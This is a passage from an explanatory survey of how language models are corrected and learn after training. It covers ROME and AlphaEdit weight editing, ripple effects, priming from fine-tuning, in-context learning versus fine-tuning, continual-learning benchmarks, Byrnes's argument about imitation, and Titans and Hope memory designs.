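Every editing method passes the first test almost perfectly, so that test does little to show which one is better. The scoring is also lenient, because an edit can count as successful even if a third answer is more probable than both the old and new ones. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME and limited fine-tuning. They more often judged ROME's text consistent with the inserted fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

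A ROME edit changes a fact in one direction only. The model stores "The Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark" separately from "Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle," so changing both takes two edits.

### Consequences of an edit

If a language model is edited to give Pierre Curie's field as medicine, it should also give medicine as the field of Marie Curie's husband, but still give Paris as his birthplace. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the changes that follow from an edit its ripple effects. They built a test from 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with about 20 or more further questions for each edit.

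Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother. One test checks the logical consequence that Prince is the brother's sibling. The model should also name the profession of Prince's sibling, and the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should give the same answer when a question uses Prince's full name. Two more tests check that Prince keeps his other siblings and that unrelated details, such as his mother, do not change.

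Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose original answers the model had known. Average accuracy on the ripple questions was still only 38% to 66%. Models nearly always applied an edit when the same subject was given another name, but did much worse on other ripple questions. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on each of the two tests that required chaining facts together.

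It also scored 37.6% on the unrelated details. The model had answered all of those questions correctly before the edit, so this is damage rather than a failure to spread. ROME hardly affected similar subjects in the earlier table, but those tests concerned other people. Much of the difference is probably because ROME's key stands for the subject, so every question about Prince may retrieve the altered value, whether it concerns his siblings or his mother.

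Facts about popular subjects are harder to edit. With ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for random facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have many more facts connected to them. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures of ROME in LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights. In about a fifth, the model gave the old answer. In 45% it gave a non-answer such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. Writing "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question scored 29 points higher than ROME in the same model, without changing any weights.

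### Editing under realistic conditions

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing could correct mistakes that models make on ordinary questions. They took questions that the models had answered wrongly, such as whom Grete Stern married, and edited in the right answers. In the usual tests, six editing methods succeeded about 96% of the time. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 2 answer freely and had another language model judge the answers, the average success rate was 38.5%.

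Much of the gap comes from help that the usual tests give the model. If the question is whom Stern married and the answer is Horacio Coppola, a test that uses teacher forcing supplies "Horacio" before checking whether the model continues with "Coppola", even if the model would have begun with another name. The usual tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. After ROME edits to Llama 3, 78.3% of answers were correct when cut off this way, but only 55.6% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. Without the cutoff, edited models often gave the right name and then repeated it several times or added something false.

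The average of 38.5% slightly understates the field's performance because one method scored 1.2%. ROME scored 58.5%, slightly less than a simple form of fine-tuning, which scored 61.1%.

In this study, single edits did little harm to unrelated facts, but repeated edits did a great deal. After 1,000 edits in a row, ROME's success rate was 0.1% in all three models, and they could answer almost none of the unrelated questions. Fine-tuning kept 53.1% of its edits in Llama 2 and 22.9% in Llama 3, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 7.2% and 0.4%. GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, left unrelated answers unchanged but got only about 2% of the edited ones right.

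Yang and colleagues also split 100 corrections into five batches and applied them with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that can insert many facts at once. The first batch worked well initially, but the model lost many of those corrections as later batches arrived, much like the 1989 network lost the ones while it learned the twos. MEMIT did best when it received all the corrections together, so a developer could save them up. But even when applied together, fewer than 30% of 1,000 edits succeeded.

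### Edits that avoid old keys

ROME makes damage to old keys expensive, but it still allows some. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict edits to directions that the old keys do not use. They collect the keys $K_0$ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute a projection $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves the layer's output for those keys exactly as it was:

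$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In the two-weight model, if $a$ is the only old key, the only permitted direction is $(0, 1)$. The edit becomes $(0, -0.75)$, which corrects $b$ and leaves the output on $a$ at 1. If the key $(0, 1)$ also needs protection, no permitted direction remains and the edit is impossible. A real layer with 100,000 keys has a similar problem, so Fang and colleagues also permit directions that the old keys use only very slightly. This makes the protection approximate in practice.

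Within the permitted directions, they choose the change that minimises

$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2$$

The first term fits the new facts, whose keys and values are $K_1$ and $V_1$. The second keeps the change to the weights small. The third penalizes changes to the outputs for $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits, but a penalty, unlike the projection, still allows some change.

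Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3, in batches of 100. With AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. Random choice would give 50%. But AlphaEdit also lowered accuracy on similar subjects from 89.5% to 67.9%. This loss is bigger than one might expect from the mathematics, because the projection protects only the keys in the Wikipedia sample, and a subject that resembles an edited one may have a key outside it.

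Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores as the original study after 2,000 edits, then continued editing. The table shows how often the models preferred the new answer for edited facts and how often they preferred the true answer for similar subjects.

| Edits | Llama 3 8B, edited facts | Llama 3 8B, similar subjects | GPT-J, edited facts | GPT-J, similar subjects |
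|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested did no better than chance. The edits may have used up the free directions, but that doesn't explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely by 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest the recovery could be an artefact of the evaluation. If so, the collapse at 5,000 may also be an artefact.

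Llama 3 also did worse on other tests. By 10,000 edits, its general knowledge score had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. After about 5,000 edits, it became much worse at refusing dangerous requests while answering harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but poorly on Gemma 2, where the edited answers won in only 45.3% of cases. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this disrupts a calculation that assumes the output is added directly to the model's internal state. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even after 2,000 edits, when the other scores looked excellent. They could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this. Both are independent researchers, and their study is a preprint. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so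 its success rate when models answer freely remains unclear.

### Training on a single text

Editing methods need a fact with a clear subject and answer. Ordinary fine-tuning can use any text, but it gives the developer less control over where the model applies what it learns. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts, most of them odd in some way. One contained strange claims about hurricanes and ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion.

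They taught each text to a separate copy of a language model during ordinary training, by substituting it for one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Each copy therefore learned from a single text that it saw 20 to 40 times. Afterwards, a copy trained on the hurricane text wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", and it also used "vermilion" to describe sand and human skin.

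Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measure it as the average factor by which the probability $P$ of the keyword $w$ rises after unrelated openings $x$ on the same theme:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid x)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid x)}\right]$$

A word whose probability rises from 0.01% to 1% has a score of 100 and is still rare, so a high score does not necessarily mean a common mistake. But the model also produced the keywords more often in its answers, so a user could see the effect. The effect was much weaker when the opening was about a different theme, such as countries or jobs.

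The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in the new text before training. Training usually caused priming when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held in three families of models. This is a problem for correcting mistakes, because a correction is most useful when the model gives the right answer a low probability, and those corrections are the most likely to affect unrelated text.

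Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming by 50% to 95% while the models still learned the texts. One, which they call "stepping-stone" augmentation, changes the training text. The other discards the largest weight changes, which pruning methods normally keep. The researchers say they discovered this method's benefit by chance.

### Updating only a few memory slots

A memory layer can also limit spill-over, because different texts use different weights in it. The layer contains many slots, and each input uses only a few of them. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) trains only the slots most specific to the new text and leaves the other weights unchanged.

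To choose them, the method uses TF-IDF, a measure that search engines use to find words characteristic of a document. In a simple version, a slot's score is

$$\text{share of the new text's memory use} \times \ln\frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of background texts and $n$ is how many of them use the slot. Suppose that there are 1,000 background texts. A slot that accounts for 10% of the new text's memory use, but that every background text also uses, scores zero. A slot that accounts for only 2%, but that just 10 background texts use, scores 0.09. Training would change the second slot and leave the first alone, although the new text uses the first more.

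On questions about facts, this method gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA adapters. The researchers acknowledge that a developer today would more naturally let the model look up such facts in stored documents. The original method needs a model built with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds these layers to existing models and reports that they learned rapidly with minimal forgetting, whereas models given full fine-tuning learned less and lost much of their ability to solve grade-school math problems.

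The choice of memory slots affects both how widely the model can apply what it learns and how much existing knowledge it loses. French described the same trade-off for separate representations in small networks. A test on factual questions is fairly favorable to sparse memory, because a fact about one person usually doesn't need to affect answers about another.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

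In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers, so repeated attempts at a single problem can provide thousands of different answers to train on. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) is an early paper on this approach.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully selected mathematics problem improved models' results in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better, and training on a single problem outperformed training on larger datasets. Selecting or designing a good problem also takes information about what models need, so "one example" slightly understates the data involved.

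The mathematics problem could hardly have taught the model any biology, so any biological facts the model used in the test must have come from its earlier training. The paper describes the sample as one that "elicits" better reasoning, which seems accurate because the model could already do some of the reasoning, and training made it do so more reliably.

This does not settle whether the model learned anything new, since it might have combined old skills in a way it would practically never have tried before. One could check by giving the original model many attempts at each test question. If the trained model only solves questions that the original solves within a reasonable number of attempts, training has mostly made existing abilities more reliable. If it solves many that the original never does, the case for a new ability is stronger. Either way, this kind of training would not be much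 use for teaching a missing fact, such as which package tool a team prefers, unless the model happened to guess it.

### How far should a correction reach?

ROME can correct one answer with a single calculation, and ordinary fine-tuning can do it by training repeatedly on one text. Deciding which other answers should change is harder, because the example alone does not contain enough information.

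When the programmer replaces npm with pnpm, the correction might apply to this project, this team, this kind of task, or some combination of them. If each of these three conditions either matters or doesn't, there are eight rules that fit the correction. The narrowest is to use pnpm only for this kind of task in this project with this team, and the broadest is to use it always. Suppose the same team then does the same kind of task in another project, where npm is right. This second example rules out the four rules that ignore the project, but four remain, and real situations differ in far more than three ways.

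Every method that changes a model's weights also determines which other inputs the change affects, usually without anyone having chosen them. ROME ties the change to a subject's name. After it edits Pierre Curie's field, the model uses the new field in other sentences that name him, but not reliably in sentences that call him Marie Curie's husband. Fine-tuning spreads the change to any inputs the network represents similarly, so training on a claim about joy can change the colour the model gives for sand. Sparse memory fine-tuning limits the change to inputs that use the same memory slots.

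Even people may disagree about which other facts an edit should change. Cohen and colleagues give the example of moving Rome from Italy to France. The Colosseum would clearly be in France too. They also expect the language spoken in Rome to change, but that depends on how Rome came to be French, and an edit that consists of one subject, one relation and one object can't specify that. Cohen and colleagues note that it is unclear how to determine automatically which distant facts an edit should affect. A programmer can supply the missing information in a sentence, such as "the team uses pnpm for everything except its older projects."

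## Correcting a model whose weights are frozen

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a script that totals a company's sales by month. The assistant writes it with pandas, a Python library for working with tables. The programmer replies that the project never uses pandas and handles tables with another library, Polars, so the assistant rewrites the script. For the rest of the session, it also uses Polars for jobs the programmer never mentioned, such as removing duplicate customers. The model has learned from one example and applied the lesson to new cases, even though its weights have not changed.

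### How a fixed network learns from its input

Attention heads let a model with frozen weights use a correction in its input. For each token, a head compares that token with the earlier ones and brings in information from each according to how well they match. Training fixes how the head makes these comparisons, but the result depends on the text. The model can therefore respond differently to "load the sales file" once the input contains a sentence about Polars, even though its weights are the same.

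In a simple case, reading examples has the same effect as training on them. Take a linear model whose weights start at zero, and suppose the input contains examples $x_i$ with targets $y_i$. If the loss is half the squared error, one gradient step on all the examples gives

$$w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$$

and the output for a new input $x$ is then

$$w \cdot x = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The right-hand side does not contain $w$. It sums the targets in the input, weighting each one by how much its example overlaps with the new input. A simplified attention head can compute this sum without changing any weights. With the single example $(1, 0)$, a target of 1 and a learning rate of 1, the output for $(0.8, -0.6)$ is 0.8. Deleting the example from the input returns the output to 0 and leaves nothing behind to interfere with other answers.

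A network has a limited number of layers, so it can perform only so many such steps in one pass over the text. Models partly overcome this limit by writing out intermediate conclusions and reading them back.

Real language models do not always behave like this linear model. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which learning from the input approximated gradient descent, but also several studies in which models generalised differently when they learned from their input than when they learned from training.

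### The reversal curse

A model fine-tuned on a sentence like "B's mother is A" often cannot answer "Who is A's son?" Berglund and colleagues documented this problem and called it the reversal curse. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared fine-tuning on a set of facts with putting the same facts in the input.

The data were 3,600 short descriptions of invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for one group of celebrities, while another group had examples in both orders. The researchers then gave the model descriptions from the first group and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

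The original model scored about that. With all the descriptions in its input, it got nearly every question right. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, much worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had come after a description in training, and the correct names had never come after one. The near-zero score therefore partly reflects which wrong answers the test offered, but the model clearly had not learned to go from description to name.

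The training loss explains why. When the name comes first in the training text, each gradient step makes the description more likely after the name, but the loss doesn't reward the model for producing the name after the description. When both are in the input, an attention head can use the description to find the name next to it. The same difference could affect the programmer's correction. A model fine-tuned only on "this project handles tables with Polars" might write the right code and still fail to answer what the project uses Polars for.

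The advantage of context was smaller in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing words with invented ones so the model could not rely on its earlier training. Fine-tuning on these documents produced some correct reversals, probably because other facts in the documents pointed to the same answers. Context still did better on reversals and on conclusions that combined two facts, but it helped very little when the model was given only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest.

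Putting information in context also has weaknesses. When the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names, the model's accuracy in context fell considerably. On some tests, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the documents in context than after fine-tuning. Long inputs also caused a kind of interference, so the researchers included only one document in eight for the largest datasets. In a separate test with an invented rule for transforming formulas, context worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. Adding more examples hardly helped context, while fine-tuning kept improving.

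Learning in context and fine-tuning can be combined. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training data and write down what followed from it, including reversals, and then fine-tuned on these inferences as well. This raised accuracy on the celebrity reversals to about the level achieved by putting the information in context, and it did better than that in many of the other tests. The main results all come from one family of models that is now several generations old, but they broadly agree with Cohen and colleagues' finding that writing a new fact before each question worked better than editing it into the weights with ROME.

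### From correction to stored note

As with npm, the assistant will probably go back to pandas in the next session unless it reads a stored note about the correction. Loading every note becomes impractical as they accumulate, so some memory systems look up only those that seem relevant. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, Mem0, which retrieved the ten most relevant notes at each step. A request to "chart last month's sales" has little in common with a note about pandas, so if ten other notes mention sales or charts, the system may not retrieve the pandas note.

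The assistant can also have the right information and not use it. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a conference talk on the same benchmark, describes an agent whose notepad held definitions from earlier medical studies. The agent decided that they belonged to a different kind of study and ignored them, although they applied. In another task, an agent forecast sales too high, lowered its forecast, and learned that the new one was too low. A person would probably have tried a number in between, but the agent went back to its first forecast.

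Notes also go out of date. Suppose the team later adopts pandas for one part of the project because a client requires it. The old note is now wrong for that part, and the model can't tell this from the note alone. One task in *Continual Learning Bench* tests a similar situation. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, where, for example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the table names and some of the data formats change. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

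A note can be too broad from the start. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on new text games. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single combination failed, a method called EvoTest added a rule to the agent's instructions against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. In the programmer's case, an assistant might summarise the correction as a rule against all large libraries, or apply it to a different project. Such mistakes would be easier to correct if the note included the reason and the original exchange. Li and colleagues similarly suggest linking each stored rule to the events that led to it.

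Developers can also train a model to take better notes. *From Player to Master* (2026) describes MemoPilot, a separate model that updates a player's notes after each game. MemoPilot was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for notes that helped over a series of games, while the player's weights stayed fixed. In both poker and rock-paper-scissors, the player with MemoPilot's notes got the highest rating among the systems compared. These are narrow games with a clear score, which is rarely available for a programmer's preferences.

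### Measuring improvement over time

Most tests of language models treat each question separately and erase the model's memory in between. A high score on such a test reveals nothing about whether the model would do better on the tenth question because of the first nine. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice on the same series of tasks, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped before every task. If the average rewards are $r_{\text{with}}$ and $r_{\text{without}}$, and the highest possible average is $r_{\max}$, the normalised gain is

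$$\frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

A system that scores 0.4 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%, because memory closed a quarter of the gap between 0.4 and a perfect score. A model that learns nothing has a gain of zero, even if its score is high.

The tasks covered six fields, including software, sales forecasting, disease studies and poker. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the input, had an average gain of 25.4%. Claude Code with the same model gained 23.9%. The two are tied on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. Almost no system learned anything useful in the disease studies, where misleading correlations hid the real pattern.

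Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for some models more than others:

| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with a notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Gemini did slightly better with the notepad, although the difference is within the margin of error. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 20.2%, practically the same as full history. The clearest failure was ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons. It gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost about $63 per run, more than three times as much as keeping the full history. The series were also fairly short, with at most some tens of tasks. Longer series would give notes more of an advantage because the full history would no longer fit.

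These models date from early 2026. Li and colleagues tested newer ones on 20 games with hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch instead of working hard. An agent plays each game five or ten times and can use what it learned in earlier attempts. Its improvement is its average score in the last two or three attempts minus its average score in the first two or three.

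| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
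| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |

OpenCode and Claude Code are programs that give a model tools and files. The row without memory is the most important for interpreting the others because it shows that the improvement came from remembering earlier attempts. The human figures look better than they should because Li and colleagues picked the best result from 21 to 30 students for every game, while each agent's best score is an average over three separate trials. Even so, several agents had a higher average score than these selected players, who did better mainly in games that required a new strategy.

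Li and colleagues also compared ways of storing experience. With Kimi K3, agents that reread the complete record of earlier games did better than agents using any of the methods that condensed experience into rules. With Claude Opus 5, two of those methods improved performance slightly more than the complete record did. Both models did better still in OpenCode, where the model could decide when to look back at earlier feedback or check a calculation.

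Changing the details of a game between attempts made it harder for some models to learn, even when the hidden rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the same game repeated, but only 2.2 when the characters or layout changed. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 4.1 and 3.5. In the promotion game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Some weaker agents remembered which menu position had worked and chose it again after the menu had changed.

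Knowing a rule was not always enough to play well. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly listed which rooms were dangerous for which guests, then gave away the safe rooms so carelessly that none was left for a later guest. It planned better in the next attempt.

### Byrnes's argument about imitation

In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a frozen model cannot acquire an open-ended ability to learn just by imitating a system that has it. He was concerned with building new concepts that later concepts can rest on, as people do over a 20-year career or as the game-playing program AlphaZero did over many games against itself. The argument hardly affects a correction about the pandas library, because the model already has the concept of a library and needs only one more piece of information.

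Byrnes imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, starting from random weights. A second network, of the kind used in language models, is trained to predict the program's next move as the program improves over a million steps. Developers then freeze the second network's weights. The frozen network may reproduce the play it was trained on quite well, but Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving over another ten million moves until it played far better than anything in its training data.

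The first program improved because an update rule changed its weights repeatedly, each change building on earlier ones. The imitator would have to achieve the same effect using only the temporary activity inside a fixed network. An ideal imitator that could search through all possible programs would eventually find the update rule and run it. But training a transformer can only find computations that a transformer with fixed weights can perform. Byrnes considers it wildly impractical for those computations to include running another large learning algorithm for millions of steps. He concludes that the only realistic way to get the result of those updates is to carry them out, and a developer who does so is no longer relying on imitation.

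By this argument, a model could imitate someone who has never studied category theory, a branch of mathematics, and the same person after a month of study. But it could not imitate the process of studying well enough to continue it through years of work in a field absent from its training data.

Byrnes proposes an experiment in which developers remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data and then put linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that the model would fail at difficult questions that the books do not answer directly, because nearly every sentence in them explains one unfamiliar concept in terms of another. Nobody has run this experiment. A benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, described in Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, comes somewhat close, with 1,899 tasks based on material such as fictional legal systems and invented game rules. But a model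 that learns a fictional legal system already knows what laws and courts are, so success on the benchmark would not refute Byrnes's prediction.

### Objections and replies

Several readers objected that a language model can do more than one pass through its layers allows. It can write down an explanation of a new idea and build on it in later passes. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could reward a model for writing explanations it can use later. Byrnes replied that such an explanation is just more text, and the model has to make sense of it afresh in every pass with the same weights. A student's notes on linear algebra are useful to her because her brain changed while she wrote them. If she could send the notes back to herself before the course, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

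This reply assumes something about how much a model can understand in a single pass, which neither side has measured. One of the critics accepted that current models are bad at this kind of learning but thought more training could produce explanations suited to the model's early layers. He also doubted that automating AI research would require much learning of this kind, since statistics, computer science and the other fields involved already have well-developed concepts that models learn in training.

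Other objections drew on experiments in which researchers trained networks on the learning histories of other programs, then froze them and watched them improve at new tasks. Byrnes answered that the networks might have copied good strategies from those programs without learning how to discover any. He proposed ending the training record well before the original program stopped improving, then checking whether the frozen network improved past that point. One critic who had cited a graph as evidence looked again and conceded that it did not show this, though he still thought other results might. The proposed check is good because it separates the two explanations and needs only one game.

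Others thought that Byrnes had blamed imitation for a weakness that belongs to the transformer. They argued that a network with a very large internal state, which it updates as it reads, could in principle run another learning algorithm within that state. Byrnes agreed that this is possible, but he does not believe that training would find such a solution or that it would run on a reasonable amount of compute.

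His argument also doesn't cover systems in which a program collects a language model's experiences, trains the model on them and repeats this indefinitely. The weights in such a system do change, so by Byrnes's definition the system as a whole is a continual learner. He doubts that this loop would let models invent useful new concepts, but he treats that as a separate question and did not defend his answer. He also doesn't claim that language models are unintelligent or could never lead to superintelligence. Even if his argument is correct, it rules out much less than it may seem to, because developers can add a training loop.

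### Whether frozen models are enough

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, think AI's inability to learn on the job is a major obstacle to making it more capable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and his colleague Sholto Douglas expected the problem to be solved soon. Amodei has suggested longer context windows as one way to address it, and others believe long contexts and well-kept notes will be enough for most work.

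The evidence up to October 2026 only partly supports Amodei and Douglas. The agents in *Learn2Play Bench* clearly learned unfamiliar rules from experience without changes to their weights, and the better ones applied those rules in new situations. But they had at most ten attempts at each game, and in *Continual Learning Bench* the best system closed only a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. No result from either benchmark resembles how much a person improves over years in a job. Amodei and Douglas may also have had in mind systems that change their weights, which neither benchmark has yet tested.

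Andrew Lampinen, who led the comparison of context and fine-tuning, thinks researchers spent too long on the wrong problem. In the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, he argues that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced catastrophic forgetting. Developers train language models in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage destroyed what the model had learned in the previous one. This is a fair point about carefully planned training, in which developers choose the data for each stage and can test the result before release, but it is less reassuring about a model that updates after every complaint. Luo and colleagues also found that larger models forgot more during fine-tuning, which suggests that scale does not always help.

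Lampinen finds that language models lack cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may then understand the old ones better, whereas language models gain less than one might expect from what they already know. He sees two possible solutions. Notes, retrieval and occasional training on what the model has written may be enough once developers combine them properly. Alternatively, AI systems may need to lose the sharp division between a context that lasts for one session and weights that stay fixed for months, since animal memory works over every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

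Others would change the design more thoroughly. In 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed an architecture that would learn both from observation and from its own actions, and switch between the two by itself. Asawa, whose benchmark results favoured plain context, also expects more from methods that update the weights. He thinks researchers keep trying to add continual learning to models not designed for it largely because so much work has already gone into training them.

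Lampinen points out that a system may not need continual learning to be useful, even in mathematics. Language models have recently contributed new insights there, although they learn new fields less efficiently than people do. Where continual learning would help, cost is often the main difficulty. A note about pandas adds a few words to one project's files, while putting the same lesson into the weights for one team would mean training and storing a separate version of at least part of the model.

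## Models that change their own weights while running

Some of Byrnes's critics argued that a network with a large internal state could run a second learning algorithm while it reads. Networks of roughly this kind already exist, and part of the network keeps training during use, following rules its developers set in advance. Other designs leave more to the model, which may write its own training text or even choose new values for its weights.

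### Training on the input itself

A model in use has no right answers to learn from, so test-time training creates a practice task from the input. Yu Sun and colleagues introduced the name in 2020 with an image classifier. Before classifying a picture, they rotated it and briefly trained the network to recognise the angle. Both tasks used the same lower layers, so practising on a foggy picture also made the network better at classifying it. The standard version restored the original weights before the next picture. An online version kept the changes and was even more accurate on a long series of pictures with the same kind of distortion.

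Akyürek and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For each puzzle, they trained a small adapter on variations of the example pairs, used it to solve the puzzle, and then discarded it. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of a public set of puzzles this way. The method learns from very few examples, but what it learns from one puzzle doesn't carry over to the next.

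### A memory that trains on every token

Later designs build the training into the network. In *Titans* (2024), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google describe a model that contains a small extra network, its memory, with weights $M$. For every token $t$ that the model reads, fixed weights compute a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the memory learns to return the value when it receives the key. The loss is the squared error between the recalled and the actual value:

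$$\ell_t(M) = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The memory then changes by a gradient step with momentum and decay:

$$S_t = \beta_t S_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell_t(M_{t-1}), \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

The gradient is large when the memory returns the wrong value, so surprising tokens change the memory most. Momentum, set by $\beta_t$, repeats part of the previous change, because the text after a surprising event is often worth storing too. Decay, set by $\alpha_t$, erases a fraction of the memory to make room. The network computes $\alpha_t$, $\beta_t$ and the learning rate $\eta_t$ from the text, so the model can learn when to store and when to erase during training, before its release.

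For example, suppose a memory has a single weight that starts at 0, with $\eta = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The first token has key 1 and value 1, so the gradient is −2 and the weight rises to 0.2. If the next tokens have key 0, they add no gradient, but momentum still raises the weight to 0.28 and then to 0.302, before decay outweighs momentum and the weight starts to fall. In a linear memory, the gradient step moves the weights in the same direction as the update that corrected $b$ in the two-weight model, so tokens with overlapping keys interfere with each other here too.

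Titans worked on inputs of more than two million tokens and found facts hidden in long texts more reliably than the models Behrouz and colleagues compared it with. A few months earlier, Yu Sun and colleagues had built similar layers without momentum or decay. Their models had up to 1.3 billion weights and kept getting better at predicting a text as they read further into it, while Mamba, a rival design, stopped improving after 16,000 tokens.

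In these tests, the memory started from the same trained values for each text, so nothing it learned from one carried over to the next. $M$ consists of weights, but it behaves like the contents of a context window. A developer could save it at the end of one session and load it at the start of the next, but decay would still limit how long a lesson lasted. At a constant rate of 0.001 per token, about 37% of a stored change remains after 1,000 further tokens and less than 1% after 5,000. Resetting the memory also removes anything bad it learned during the session, and the rest of the network never changed.

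### Fast and slow blocks in Hope

Decay creates a trade-off in a single memory between learning quickly and remembering for long. Google's Hope, which Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nested Learning*, divides memory among parts that change at different speeds. They argue that a standard transformer has only two speeds, since attention responds to every token and the weights never change after training. Hope combines a version of the Titans memory that also learns how to modify its own updates with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at intervals. A block with interval $C$ collects its updates over $C$ tokens and then applies them together.

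Suppose three blocks update their weights every 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens. Over a text of 8,192 tokens, the first updates 512 times, the second 32 times and the third twice. The first can learn a correction almost at once but may soon overwrite it, while the third responds slowly and may still hold information that the faster blocks have lost.

Hope, with 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 57.2% on a group of language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 52.3% for a standard transformer. Hope scored only slightly higher than Titans, and the tests consist of separate short questions, so the results are weak evidence about the slow blocks. They also do not show whether anything a slow block learned would help in a new session.

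### SEAL writes its own training text

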